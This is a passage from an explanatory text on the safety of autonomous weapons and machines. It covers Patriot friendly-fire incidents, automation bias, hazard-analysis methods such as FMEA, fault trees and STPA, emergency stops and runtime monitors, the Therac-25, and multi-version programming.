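| 20 | 11.1 | 2.8 | 3.1 | 17.0 |
| 40 | 22.2 | 5.6 | 12.3 | 40.1 |
| 72 | 40.0 | 10.0 | 40.0 | 90.0 |

Suppose the tank is travelling at 40 km/h when it turns off the road 35 metres from a house. It would stop about 40 centimetres short of the wall if there were no radio delay, but with the delay it hits the wall at about 26 km/h.

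The tank's specification required it to stop within 30 metres of receiving an order to halt. It needs only 12, but it travels 28 metres before the order arrives. Two seconds is also an optimistic estimate of the officer's reaction time, because a tank that leaves the road might be going around a pothole. Each second the officer spends wondering adds 11 metres.

Radio contact can also fail altogether, as it reportedly did when Russia tried out the Uran-9, a small radio-controlled tank with a 30 mm cannon, in Syria. According to press accounts of a 2018 conference talk, Andrei Anisimov, a researcher at a Russian defence ministry institute, counted 17 losses of control lasting up to a minute and two lasting up to an hour and a half. He also reportedly said that the link worked over 300 to 500 metres among buildings, instead of the several kilometres its developers had promised.

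These numbers all go back to one talk, and a failure rate can't be calculated from them without the hours of operation. But the speaker, a defence ministry researcher, had little reason to exaggerate the faults of a Russian weapon. A vehicle that lost contact for one minute and kept moving at 40 km/h would travel 667 metres. Designers can make it halt whenever it loses contact, but then it may halt under enemy fire.

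### A Patriot battery shoots down a British Tornado

Two of the best-documented failures of human supervision involved the Patriot, the air defence system with the faulty clock at Dhahran in 1991. In semi-automatic mode, the Patriot fires only if an operator authorises the shot, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, an American system from the 1970s for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriots work much lower, where many friendly aircraft fly and mistakes are easier to make.

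At 2:48 a.m. on 23 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, an RAF Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait and had just begun to descend. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a Patriot crew on the ground was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on its radar screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, was coming straight at them. The crew sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and received no reply. They had about one minute to decide. They fired, as their rules for self-defence allowed, and killed the Tornado's pilot and navigator.

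The Patriot's computer classified objects largely by the way they flew. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles were broad, to cover the many types available around the world, and a Tornado descending toward that airfield met them. The inquiry thought the army should have limited the criteria to the missiles Iraq was known to have. The crew saw only a symbol showing the computer's conclusion, and their one separate check on it was the query.

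The query failed because the Tornado's transponder, which answers such queries, had a fault. The most likely cause was a power failure that set off no warning in the cockpit. The battery's encrypted query was working, but nobody had loaded the codes for the simpler, unencrypted query that all coalition aircraft used. The inquiry counted the missing codes as a contributory factor, although loading them would not have helped if the power failure had disabled the whole transponder.

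The battery also lacked its communications equipment, which was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery's radio. They did not have information about the wider airspace that would probably have helped them recognise a Tornado whose transponder was not working.

Waiting would probably have saved the aircraft, because the computer would have reclassified it when its path changed. But if it had been a real missile, waiting could have killed the crew. It is unclear how long they could have waited. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a review of the army's programme for fitting equipment to its users, puts the decision time at less than ten seconds. The British inquiry put it at one minute, and a reason to prefer that figure is that the inquiry had the aircraft's recorder and witness statements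 from both countries. But the two figures may measure different intervals.

### A Navy jet near Karbala

After the Tornado's loss, commanders told the batteries to keep their launchers on standby. The computers stayed in automatic mode but could not fire until somebody made a launcher ready, so that people could check each target first.

On 2 April a missile track appeared near Karbala in central Iraq. According to Hawley, the officer directing the batteries from the battalion's command post gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare them. The officer did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first launcher to become ready fired and killed Lieutenant Nathan White, who was flying a Navy F/A-18 back to his carrier. Keeping the launchers on standby and readying them when a threat appeared were both sensible, but in automatic mode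 a ready launcher could fire without a further order.

US Central Command, which ran the war, gave a different account. It found that one battery mistook the jet for a missile and notified the command centre, which also labelled it a missile, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). Seconds later, a second battery made the same mistake and concluded that the supposed missile was aimed at the battery itself. The reports made the operators "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the same hostile missile", and the command centre ordered two launches. Central Command did not explain how the operators could mistake a jet for something so much faster.

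According to Hawley, radar interference had created a false track, so the interceptor flew toward a missile that did not exist and its own seeker found the jet. Ding (2024) adds in *Machine Failing*, a study of software in military accidents, that Patriot radars close to one another could together produce such false trajectories when following the same aircraft. That would reconcile much of the two accounts, since the operators would have been tracking a real jet with a false missile path, but it does not settle whether the command centre meant to fire.

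If two batteries each make an error once in 1,000 tracks for unrelated reasons, both will make it once in a million. But if their radars created the error jointly, the second battery's report was almost no evidence that the missile was real.

### Automation bias

*Automation bias* is people's tendency to accept a machine's output even when they have reason to doubt it. Hawley considers it a main cause of the shootdowns, and describes a culture of "Reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question". The army's own tests had shown that the Patriot sometimes misclassified what it tracked, but that knowledge did not reach the crews' training, which consisted largely of drilling routines. According to an army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had also trained mainly against ballistic missiles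 for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft had atrophied.

It is easy to understand why the crews trusted the Patriots. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defence secretary, counted about 41,000 coalition flights during the 30 days of the campaign, and nine ballistic missiles that threatened areas the Patriots were defending. The Patriots engaged all nine missiles and two friendly aircraft. That is one wrong engagement per 20,500 flights, which makes the system seem reliable.

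But crews had to judge only the rare objects that the computer classified as hostile, and of the 11 that Patriots fired at, two, or 18 percent, were friendly. When real targets are so rare, a system can classify nearly everything correctly and still raise many false alarms. These figures are only a rough guide to the computer's accuracy, because one flight could pass several batteries and the count leaves out false alarms at which nobody fired. Ding gives a higher share, three in 12, because he includes an American F-16 whose pilot fired on a Patriot battery after the battery's radar locked on to the jet.

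The crew that shot down the Tornado is a weaker example of automation bias than it first appears, because they checked the computer's answer and the check seemed to confirm it. The best reasons for doubt were in test reports that had not influenced their training. The crew at Karbala had more reason for caution, since commanders had just changed the procedure because of the Tornado shootdown. Hawley warns against putting too much blame on the operators, who did what the army had trained them to do. On this evidence, the bias was at least as strong in the army as an organisation as it was in the operators.

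### What the army changed

After the second shootdown, the US Air Force, which controlled the Patriots' operations, barred them from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive before anyone can get permission, so Hawley thinks the rule ended the Patriot's part in the war. Iraq launched no more missiles for the Patriots to stop, so nobody learned what harm the rule might have done.

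In December 2004 the U.S. Army announced changes to the hardware, software and procedures. The Defense Science Board called for more operator control and better information sharing between air defence systems. The Army tried moving the decision to fire from two people in a van to a larger team at battalion headquarters. Trainers began to include incidents like those of 2003 and to teach crews how to question a classification. The RAF commander who reviewed the British inquiry recommended that every aircraft test its transponder with a controller after take-off, and that every kind of transponder failure trigger a cockpit warning.

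These repairs did not fully work. Hawley reports that when the army tested new Patriot software in 2006, simulated shootdowns of friendly aircraft were still "all-too-frequent". In 2017 he wrote that they still occurred in tests, especially when events departed from the script. The army had not substantially lengthened training, and it still moved people to other jobs before they became proficient.

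More operator control helps only if the operator knows something the computer doesn't. Official policy required "positive human control", which Hawley says often meant little more than "a warm body" at the controls. In his view, a weapon with a poorly trained crew is fully automatic in practice, regardless of its official classification.

Friendly fire of this kind still happens. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea and narrowly missed another. Seck's *Five minutes of chaos* reports that investigators blamed a series of quick missteps after a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment. Navy officials called the incident preventable, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025).

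### Whether the wider process catches what the supervisor misses

UNIDIR argued in 2016 that human-machine teams would not be enough, on their own, to prevent unintended harm from autonomous weapons. It said that automating part of a person's work changes the rest of it too, though designers tend to assume otherwise. The operator's job gets harder when the machine acts without a new instruction, when the operator misunderstands how it works, and when its display gives little sign of what it will do next. The officer at Karbala misunderstood what a ready launcher would do, and it fired before anyone could correct the mistake. UNIDIR added that a commander may sometimes prefer radio silence, which hides a weapon from the enemy, to a link that would let an operator stop it.

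A more reassuring assessment came from CNA, a research organisation that works for the US Navy. In *AI and Autonomy in War*, Lewis (2018) examined common fears about autonomous weapons, including that they could not tell soldiers from civilians and that nobody would be accountable for what they did. He concluded that the real risk of civilian casualties and friendly fire from these concerns is low. In his view, some of the fears don't match the technology, and others ignore the larger process within which armed forces use any weapon.

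Lewis thinks the public debate about autonomous weapons concentrates on the wrong dangers, though he does not claim the weapons are safe. He compares the debate to the oil company BP telling its employees to put lids on their coffee cups three years before one of its rigs exploded. He would rather discuss dangers such as poor testing, inadequate preparation and targeting decisions that nobody can explain. He knew the Patriot's record and had briefed the Defense Science Board's task force on it. He and UNIDIR therefore agree on more than a reader would expect from their conclusions.

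They differ on how much protection the rest of the process provides when the supervisor fails. Suppose three checks each miss one error in ten. One error in 1,000 gets past all three if they fail for unrelated reasons, but one in ten does if a single cause makes them fail together. The missing communications equipment in Kuwait came close to being such a cause. Without it, the crew lacked the wider air picture and direct contact with headquarters, and the inquiry believed its absence might also explain the missing codes. Separately, planners had written the procedures for returning aircraft without considering where the Patriot batteries were.

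Two aircraft shot down in 41,000 flights is a low rate, which supports Lewis. UNIDIR had no comparable record for autonomous weapons and argued mostly by analogy with reactors, spacecraft and airliners. But in the Tornado case, the wider process failed along with the crew. A process that depends on radio links and up-to-date codes is likely to be weakest in the confusion of a war's first days, when crews most need it.

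### Software settled before its users could correct it

Ding traces the causes of such accidents back years or even decades. American military contractors have usually followed the waterfall model. They write down the requirements, then design, build, test and deliver the software. Soldiers and sailors get to try it near the end, when major changes cost too much. Ding argues that this produces confusing controls, leaves some dangers undiscovered and makes it hard to remove those that users do find. He examines three accidents and one success.

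In July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis combat system had correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending, as an attacking jet might. The display did not show whether an aircraft's altitude was rising or falling, so operators had to compare readings from different times in their heads or on paper. Only about four minutes passed between the aircraft's appearance on radar and the decision to fire. Matt Jaffe, an engineer who had served on warships in Vietnam, had argued furiously with his boss in the 1970s for an indicator that would show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending.

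In a competing explanation, Aegis automatically gave the airliner a new track number, and its old number went to a Navy aircraft landing far away. Crew members who asked about the old number would then have received the Navy aircraft's altitude. That looks like the unlikely combination of events that Perrow's theory predicts. Ding replies that designers could have foreseen it and added an alert for changed numbers.

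The second accident Ding examines involves the Patriot missile system. Its contractor, Raytheon, didn't have users do most of their testing until development was nearly complete, and the system's trouble identifying friendly aircraft was well known before the war. He also attributes the clock error at Dhahran to the distance between developers and crews.

His third example is the destroyer USS John S. McCain, which turned suddenly and hit an oil tanker near Singapore in 2017, killing ten sailors. The ship's new steering system used touch screens instead of mechanical throttles. Its backup mode let crew members at different stations take over the steering, so they lost track of who controlled which propeller. When the Navy later surveyed its crews, they overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls.

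A successful example is the program that scheduled flights during the evacuation of Kabul in August 2021. Kessel Run, the US Air Force's own software unit, had developed it in short cycles with constant advice from users. When the number of flights overloaded the program, the team made several repairs within 12 hours, based on what users said they needed.

The accidents fit the theory, but Ding selected them because they were accidents. If most American military software of the period came from the same process, the process alone cannot explain why these systems failed and others did not. Kabul is a single success that lasted 17 days and involved a program that fired no weapons. Changing how Raytheon wrote software would not have repaired the Tornado's transponder. Still, Ding accounts for an earlier failure that a study of the crew's last minute would miss. Testers had found that the Patriot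 could mistake an aircraft for an anti-radiation missile, and the army went to war without correcting the problem or training its operators to expect it.

### The school in Minab

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. American planners used the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence and helps plan strikes. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the two countries hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. One American strike hit a primary school in Minab. A UN mission counted 157 deaths, while Iranian state media reported 182.

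Press accounts disagree about the software's part in this. International Business Times UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) describes an unreleased Pentagon review that cited outdated intelligence, cuts to staff who work to prevent civilian harm, and reliance on Palantir's system. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, as Outlook India reported in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was an unlikely cause and that the strike probably reflected a common human error. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Maven had recommended the site as a target. The Pentagon had not published its findings as of 26 November.

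The pace of the strikes does not by itself rule out careful review. Checking each of 1,000 targets for ten minutes would take 167 hours, which seven people working around the clock could do in a day. But the reviewers also need better information than the software has. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* points out that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt that the site was military. A reviewer could have noticed the site's new walls and separate entrance by comparing satellite images with older ones.

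## Finding hazards early and limiting what the machine can do

The Patriot crew in Kuwait had about a minute to catch their computer's mistake, but a machine's designers have months. They can use some of that time for *hazard analysis*, a systematic search for ways the machine could cause harm. They can then change the design to remove some of the dangers, and restrict what the machine can do where dangers remain.

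Suppose a team has to keep the imaginary tank from hitting buildings. The team has drawings of the engine, brakes, radio, cameras and computers, but nobody has built the tank yet, so the design is still easy to change.

### Failure tables and fault trees

The team could begin with a *failure modes and effects analysis* (FMEA), listing how each part of the tank could fail and what would happen if it did. They would rate each failure from 1 to 5 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, and multiply the three ratings to get a risk priority number between 1 and 125.

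| Part | Failure | Effect | Severity | Likelihood | Difficulty of detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite receiver | Position is 10 metres out | Tank drives through front gardens | 4 | 4 | 4 | 64 |
| Radio | Loses the halt order | Officer cannot stop the tank | 5 | 3 | 2 | 30 |
| Headlamp | Burns out | Cameras miss obstacles at night | 3 | 4 | 2 | 24 |
| Brake valve | Sticks shut | Tank does not slow down | 5 | 2 | 2 | 20 |

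The table draws attention to the satellite receiver, which the team might have overlooked because it would keep working with only a slight error. But it also ranks a burnt-out headlamp above a stuck brake valve. The ratings only put failures in order, and a 4 is not exactly twice as bad as a 2, so their product has no precise meaning. *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) applied FMEA to a car's collision avoidance system and produced a similar ranking. An attacker posing as a sensor had the highest possible severity but scored only 15, while some failures of moderate severity scored 18. FMEA also considers causes one at a time, so it can miss harm that happens only when two things fail at once.

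A *fault tree* shows how failures can combine to cause an accident. Engineers at Bell Laboratories developed the method in the early 1960s for the Minuteman missile, according to *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015). The team starts with the event it wants to prevent and works backwards through its causes, joining them with "and" or "or". For example, the tank hits a building if it heads for one *and* does not stop. It heads for one if its position estimate is wrong, *or* the network labels a wall as road, *or* the steering jams. It does not stop if the brakes fail *or* no halt order arrives.

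The team then looks for the smallest sets of causes that are enough to produce the collision. This tree has 3 × 2 = 6 of them, each a pair, so no single failure shown in it can cause the collision. But if the steering and the brakes both depend on one hydraulic pump, a broken pump is enough by itself. The team will find this weakness in the tree only if somebody knows about the pump and includes it in both branches.

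Both methods suit parts that break or wear out. They are much less likely to reveal the problem with the tank that counted a house as 200 metres of road, because no part of that tank failed. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes a similar case from the US Navy. During a planned test, a pilot aimed at the aircraft in front and fired a dummy missile. The software could substitute another missile if the chosen one was badly placed. An antenna was in the dummy missile's path, so the software fired a live missile instead.

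Software also makes the probabilities in a fault tree harder to estimate. The team can use records of many valves to estimate how often a valve sticks, but bugs do not cause failures at random, so a probability for one is often little more than a guess.

### STPA, step by step

Leveson based a method called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) on her theory that accidents come from inadequate control. STPA begins with the *losses* that the people involved want to prevent. For the tank, these include injury, damage to buildings and failure to reach the depot.

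Next the team states the *hazards* for the tank as a whole, such as "The tank is closer to a building than its stopping distance." Brake failure is only one possible cause of this hazard, and a team that started there could overlook the others. Leveson and Thomas recommend listing no more than about seven to ten hazards, and advise against using the word "unsafe" in them, because the list is meant to define that word. The team then turns the hazard into a design rule that the tank must always have room to stop. A second rule says that if the tank does get too close anyway, something must detect this and limit the damage.

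The team then draws the *control structure*, a diagram of which people and components give commands to which others, and what information comes back. The officer sends destinations and halt orders to the planner. The planner sends a path and a speed to the vehicle computer, which operates the engine, tracks and brakes. Measurements travel back up the diagram. Drawing it can already reveal a problem, such as an officer whose only view of the tank comes from the planner's map.

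The team then asks how each command could create a hazard. There are four ways, and the table shows them for the command to brake.

| How the command can be unsafe | Example for the tank |
|---|---|
| Missing | The computer does not brake when a house is within stopping distance |
| Wrongly given | The computer brakes on a level crossing as a train approaches |
| Mistimed | The computer brakes a second after the last point at which the tank could stop |
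| Of the wrong duration | The computer releases the brakes while the tank is still sliding toward the wall |

Finally, the team looks for ways each of these could happen. The computer might not brake for the house because the network has labelled the wall as road, because the map is older than the house, or because the planner's formula ranks driving through it as the best route. The cause might also be mechanical, such as a brake valve that sticks even though the computer gave the right command. The team turns these explanations into requirements, such as "the planner must never treat a building as passable".

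Leveson and Thomas tell analysts to list an unsafe command even when a safeguard already exists, because the safeguard might not work. They call their four categories of unsafe command "provably complete", but the method cannot list every situation in which a command might be unsafe, so analysts still have to think of cases such as the level crossing themselves.

The diagram also doesn't show which parts are physically close together. It shows that the emergency stop can cut power to the tracks, but not that its cable runs beside a hot exhaust pipe. A fire there could disable both the engine controls and the stop, and an engineer walking round the vehicle with a torch might notice this risk sooner than one studying the diagram.

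### How the methods compare in practice

According to Leveson and Thomas, STPA had in every evaluation found all the accident scenarios the older methods found and many more, at much lower cost. Two published comparisons are less favourable to STPA.

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner divided 21 students into three groups. Each group used STPA, FMEA and fault trees, each on a different system: train doors, anti-lock brakes and a device that warns pilots of a collision. STPA produced 44 percent of the safety requirements that the groups wrote down, FMEA 33 percent and fault trees 23 percent. These percentages compare the methods with one another but don't measure what all three missed. STPA was also the slowest, at an average of 116 minutes against 94 for FMEA and 88 for fault trees. Sessions lasted two hours, so the STPA groups may have run out of time. The experiment is modest evidence for STPA, since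 it had only nine sessions and most of the students had little experience of safety analysis.

In the study by Sulaman and colleagues, FMEA found 21 hazards and STPA found 22. Both methods found 13 of these hazards, but STPA missed eight that FMEA found. That contradicts the claim that STPA finds everything the older methods do, at least when ordinary analysts use it.

The overlap also allows a rough estimate of how many hazards both methods missed. FMEA found 13 of STPA's 22 hazards, or 59 percent. If the 21 hazards FMEA found were the same share of all the hazards in the system, the total would be 21 ÷ 0.59, or about 36, which leaves five or six undiscovered. The real number is probably higher, because both methods will tend to find the obvious hazards.

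It is sensible to use more than one method. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) says that Waymo uses fault trees, FMEA and STPA, and values STPA for finding dangers from less obvious interactions between parts. The work need not be enormous. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) cites a pilot study at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects in an online service. Google judged that finding them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents, although this is easier to judge after the incidents have happened.

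### Taking the danger out

The most dependable protection is to remove the hazard. Kroll and colleagues prefer this to adding controls, because a hazard that does not exist needs no controls.

The team might ask whether the depot run needs a tank. At 40 km/h, a 57-tonne tank carries about 3.5 million joules of kinetic energy. A 5-tonne truck at 20 km/h carries about 77,000 joules, one forty-sixth as much. The truck could still break a garden wall, but it would be much less likely to bring down a house. The army could also move the route to empty land, where a stray tank would have nothing to hit.

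These measures work whatever the software does, provided that something other than the software enforces them. A gearbox that cannot drive the vehicle faster than 20 km/h still limits its speed when the planner fails, but a limit written in the planner's code does not. The measures also make the machine slower or less capable, so an army that needs a tank near houses will have to accept and control some of the danger.

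### A stop, a watchdog and a monitor

An *emergency stop* halts the machine without relying on its main software, as the radio stop did for TerraMax. On the tank, springs could apply the brakes unless an electric current holds them off. Pressing the stop button would cut the current, and so would a broken wire or a flat battery. Many faults in the stop would therefore halt the tank unnecessarily, which is better than leaving it with no working stop.

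The officer may not notice the trouble in time to press the button. A *watchdog* is a timer that cuts the same current unless the main program resets it at short intervals, say every fifth of a second. If the program crashes while the tank is moving at 40 km/h, the tank travels at most 2.2 metres before the watchdog cuts the current.

However, a watchdog timer detects only that a program has stopped resetting it. A program that has planned a route through a house will still reset the timer on time. The timer may also keep being reset if the planning task has died but the task that resets it is still running. Michael Barr's theory about the Camry involved a partial failure of this kind.

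To catch a program that is running but wrong, the team can add a *runtime monitor*, a simple, separate program that takes over when the machine is about to cross a limit. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes the usual arrangement, called Simplex. The monitor switches between a complex controller, which drives well but isn't guaranteed to be safe, and a simple one, which can do little except keep the machine out of danger. Engineers first proposed Simplex as a safe way to try out new control software, so it would suit a team that makes last-minute changes, as TerraMax's did.

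The monitor does not need to know where the depot is. It brakes when

distance to the nearest building ahead ≤ vt + v²/2a + margin

The first two terms on the right are again the stopping distance, but t is now a machine's delay instead of the supervising officer's. Suppose the monitor checks ten times a second and the brakes take 0.3 seconds to take effect, so t is at most 0.4 seconds. The brakes slow the tank at 5 metres per second squared, and the margin is 10 metres to allow for an error of that size in the satellite position.

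| Speed (km/h) | Metres during delay | Metres while braking | Margin | Distance at which the monitor brakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.2 | 3.1 | 10 | 15.3 |
| 40 | 4.4 | 12.3 | 10 | 26.8 |
| 72 | 8.0 | 40.0 | 10 | 58.0 |

The tank left the road at 40 km/h, 35 metres from a house, and the officer's order came too late. The monitor would have braked at 26.8 metres and stopped the tank about 10 metres short of the house.

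On a village street with houses 10 metres from the road, a 10-metre margin would not let the tank move at all if it might turn straight toward a house. With better positioning and a 2-metre margin, the tank has 8 metres in which to stop, and the formula allows 26 km/h. The monitor's rule therefore works as a speed limit near buildings, and the team can use it to calculate how much faster the tank could go with a better sensor.

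The rule fails if the numbers in it are wrong. On wet clay, the tank might slow by only 2 metres per second squared. At 40 km/h it would then need 35 metres to stop, but the monitor would still not brake until the wall was 26.8 metres away, and the tank would hit it at about 21 km/h. If the team assumed wet clay everywhere, the monitor would brake at 45 metres, but the tank would then stop needlessly on many dry roads, and its crews would be tempted to switch the monitor off.

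### When one fault disables two protections

Suppose the main program loses control of the tank once in 10,000 hours of driving, and the emergency stop fails once in 100 uses. If the two failures are independent, they coincide once in 10,000 × 100 = 1,000,000 hours. For simplicity, we assume that each double failure ends in a collision.

Now suppose that 5 percent of control faults also disable the stop, perhaps because the controls and the stop share a power supply. Out of 10,000 losses of control, 500 disable the stop. In the other 9,500, the stop fails once in 100 times, causing another 95 collisions. The total is 595 collisions, compared with 100 if the failures were independent, so the rate is about six per million hours instead of one. An army with 500 tanks, each driving 2,000 hours a year, would have about six collisions a year rather than the one its engineers had promised.

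| Design | Collisions per million hours |
|---|---|
| Stop fails once in 100 uses, no shared faults | 1.0 |
| Stop fails once in 100 uses, 5% of control faults disable it | 5.95 |
| Stop fails once in 1,000 uses, 5% of control faults disable it | 5.1 |
| Stop fails once in 100 uses, 1% of control faults disable it | 2.0 |

Making the stop ten times as reliable hardly reduces collisions, because most of them come from the shared faults. Giving the stop its own battery would prevent more collisions than buying better parts for it.

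Engineers cannot easily measure the 5 percent, because the army would have to drive about a million hours to see 100 losses of control, and only about five of them would involve a shared fault. Butler and Finelli similarly argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming that separately written programs fail independently when the required reliability is extremely high. Kroll and colleagues warn that organisations nevertheless multiply small probabilities together and ignore the tiny result, which gives them a false sense of control.

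Leveson and Thomas describe a shared fault on an airliner. The maker of its lithium-ion batteries had calculated that a cell would vent once in 10 million flight hours, but in 2013 two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks. The aircraft had a system to clear smoke, but the battery malfunction also shut down the unit that powered it, so its valves could not move to clear the smoke properly.

The chance that the stop won't work when needed depends partly on how often somebody tests it. If a hidden fault disables it once in 10,000 hours on average, and the crew tests it every 200 hours, each fault will go unnoticed for about 100 hours on average, so the stop won't work about 1 percent of the time. Testing it every 20 hours would reduce this to about 0.1 percent. *Expecting the Unexpected* (Marron, Limonad and colleagues, 2020) likewise recommends that autonomous systems check their own equipment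 before they need it.

### The Therac-25 and the missing interlocks

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled machine that treated cancer patients with radiation. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reports six massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, which killed some patients and seriously injured others. Only 11 machines were in use, according to lecture slides by the computer scientist Dror Feitelson.

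The machine could treat a patient directly with a weak electron beam, or use a much stronger one to produce X-rays. The strong beam was safe only with the right equipment between it and the patient. Feitelson's slides attribute the overdoses to race conditions in how the software read the operator's typing. If an operator chose the wrong treatment and corrected it quickly, one part of the program could act on the correction while another kept the old setting. The patient could then receive the strong beam with the equipment in the wrong position.

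An *interlock* is a device that physically prevents a dangerous combination, such as a switch that keeps the beam off until the right equipment is in place. *The Therac-25 Incidents* reports that an older model, the Therac-20, also contained the software error that caused the deaths at a hospital in Tyler, Texas, but that its hardware interlocks limited the consequences. The Therac-25's designers left out the hardware interlocks and, as Hackaday's *Killed by a Machine* (2015) puts it, relied on "the controlling computer alone for safety".

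This comparison is unusually good evidence for interlocks because the two machines had the same software error but different protection against it. Nobody had recognised the error as a danger in the Therac-20. The machine's apparently good safety record was partly due to its hardware interlocks, and engineers who credited the software would have concluded that the interlocks were unnecessary.

Hazard analysis did not prevent the mistake. The manufacturer, AECL, drew up a fault tree for the Therac-25 in 1983 but apparently left out software errors. After the accidents, the company announced a hardware circuit that would detect an unsafe level of radiation and shut off the beam after a single pulse. Leveson and Turner describe the circuit as independent protection against a wide range of hardware and software failures. It only had to measure the beam, much as the tank's monitor measures the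 distance to a wall, so it could work without identifying the bug.

Hardware backups can have the same weakness. Thirty years after the accidents, Leveson observed in *The Therac-25* that software often controls the hardware backups manufacturers still use. One bug could then defeat both the software protection and its backup, even though a diagram would show two protections.

### Twenty-seven programs with the same mistakes

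The reason for having different people write a program and its backup is that they will presumably make different mistakes, so the two programs should rarely fail on the same input. Knight and Leveson reported the best-known test of this assumption in 1986, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

Twenty-seven students at universities in Virginia and California each wrote a program from the same specification, without discussing it with one another. The program had to examine simulated radar reflections and decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. After each version passed 200 trial cases, Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more and compared its answers with those of a reference program that had already gone through several million tests.

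Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst gave correct results more than 99 percent of the time. If the programs had failed independently at their measured rates, two or more would have failed together on about 127 of the million tests. Two or more actually failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times as many. On two of those tests, eight programs failed at once.

In one pair, Program 20, from California, failed on 936 inputs, including all 323 on which Program 8, from Virginia, failed. By chance, they would have been expected to share fewer than one failure. If these two programs and a third had voted on the answer, there would have been no correct majority on any of those 323 inputs.

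The students had misunderstood the same difficult points. A program can check whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring the angle at one of them, which is either 0 or 180 degrees if they do. More than one student remembered only one of these cases. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification, which they had corrected after earlier researchers used it. A faulty specification would have been worse, since every programmer who followed it would have built in the same error. Leveson and Turner say that most computer-related accidents come from errors in the requirements, and extra versions do not protect against those.

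The experiment was limited to student programmers and programs of at most about 1,000 lines. It counted a single wrong value among 241 results as a failure, even if the launch decision was right. Knight and Leveson warned that other problems might give different results, and did not conclude that multiple versions were useless. A second version can still catch many errors, but engineers should not multiply the versions' failure rates as if the versions failed independently. Supporters of the technique attacked the study, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accused them of inaccuracies.

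Cost used to discourage most engineers from writing many versions of a program. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that language models have made programs much cheaper to produce, and that people have begun to experiment with many versions again. But versions from one language model come from the same training, while the students had separate educations, so the model's versions may well share even more mistakes than the students' programs did.

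### Where stopping is dangerous

All the tank's protections put it in a *safe state*, where it can wait without harming anyone. Halting in an open field is a good safe state, but an aircraft in flight has no equivalent. Knight and Leveson describe two systems that each compared the outputs of a pair of programs. On the railways around Gothenburg, the signals turned red if the programs disagreed. On an Airbus A310, a disagreement between the programs controlling the flaps caused the system to disconnect, and the crew used backup procedures to fly on and land.

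Even on the ground, braking can be the wrong response. If automatic brakes come on during take-off, they can leave an aircraft too slow to fly and without enough runway to stop. Marron and colleagues suggest general rules such as "when you cannot understand what is happening, slow down", but how to follow them depends on the situation. A delivery robot in a factory can stop immediately, while a car on a motorway should reduce its speed. Sometimes it is better to leave, as drivers did when they met the 2011 tsunami in Japan and turned round.

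A level crossing is the obvious problem for the tank. The team could program it to clear the rails before halting, but reaching the safe state would then depend on the steering, engine and software, any of which might have failed. It is simpler to let the tank enter a crossing only when no train is due and there is room for it on the far side. The tank could still break down on the rails, but it would be less likely to stop there.

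A protection can also block the action that would prevent an accident. Thrust reversers slow an aircraft after landing but are dangerous in the air, so software keeps them shut until it detects that the aircraft is on the ground. Leveson and Thomas describe a Tupolev that landed in Moscow in 2012. It touched down so softly in a crosswind that the switches that sense weight on the wheels did not activate. The pilots expected the reversers to open and applied high engine power to stop sooner. The reversers stayed shut, and the aircraft accelerated off the runway into an embankment. A hazard analysis of the tank must therefore also cover the monitor, including when it brakes for a wall that isn't there.

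### Protecting a machine that contains learned components

The last step of STPA is harder with a learned planner, because there may be no line of code that explains why the planner might fail to brake. *RL-STPA* (2026) adapts the method to controllers that learn by trial and error. It reinterprets the steps because they no longer correspond neatly to parts that engineers designed.

A monitor avoids some of this difficulty because it limits what the network can do even if nobody understands the network. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) distinguishes a controller's capability from its authority. The tank's network may be capable of planning an excellent route, but it has authority over the tracks only while the monitor allows it.

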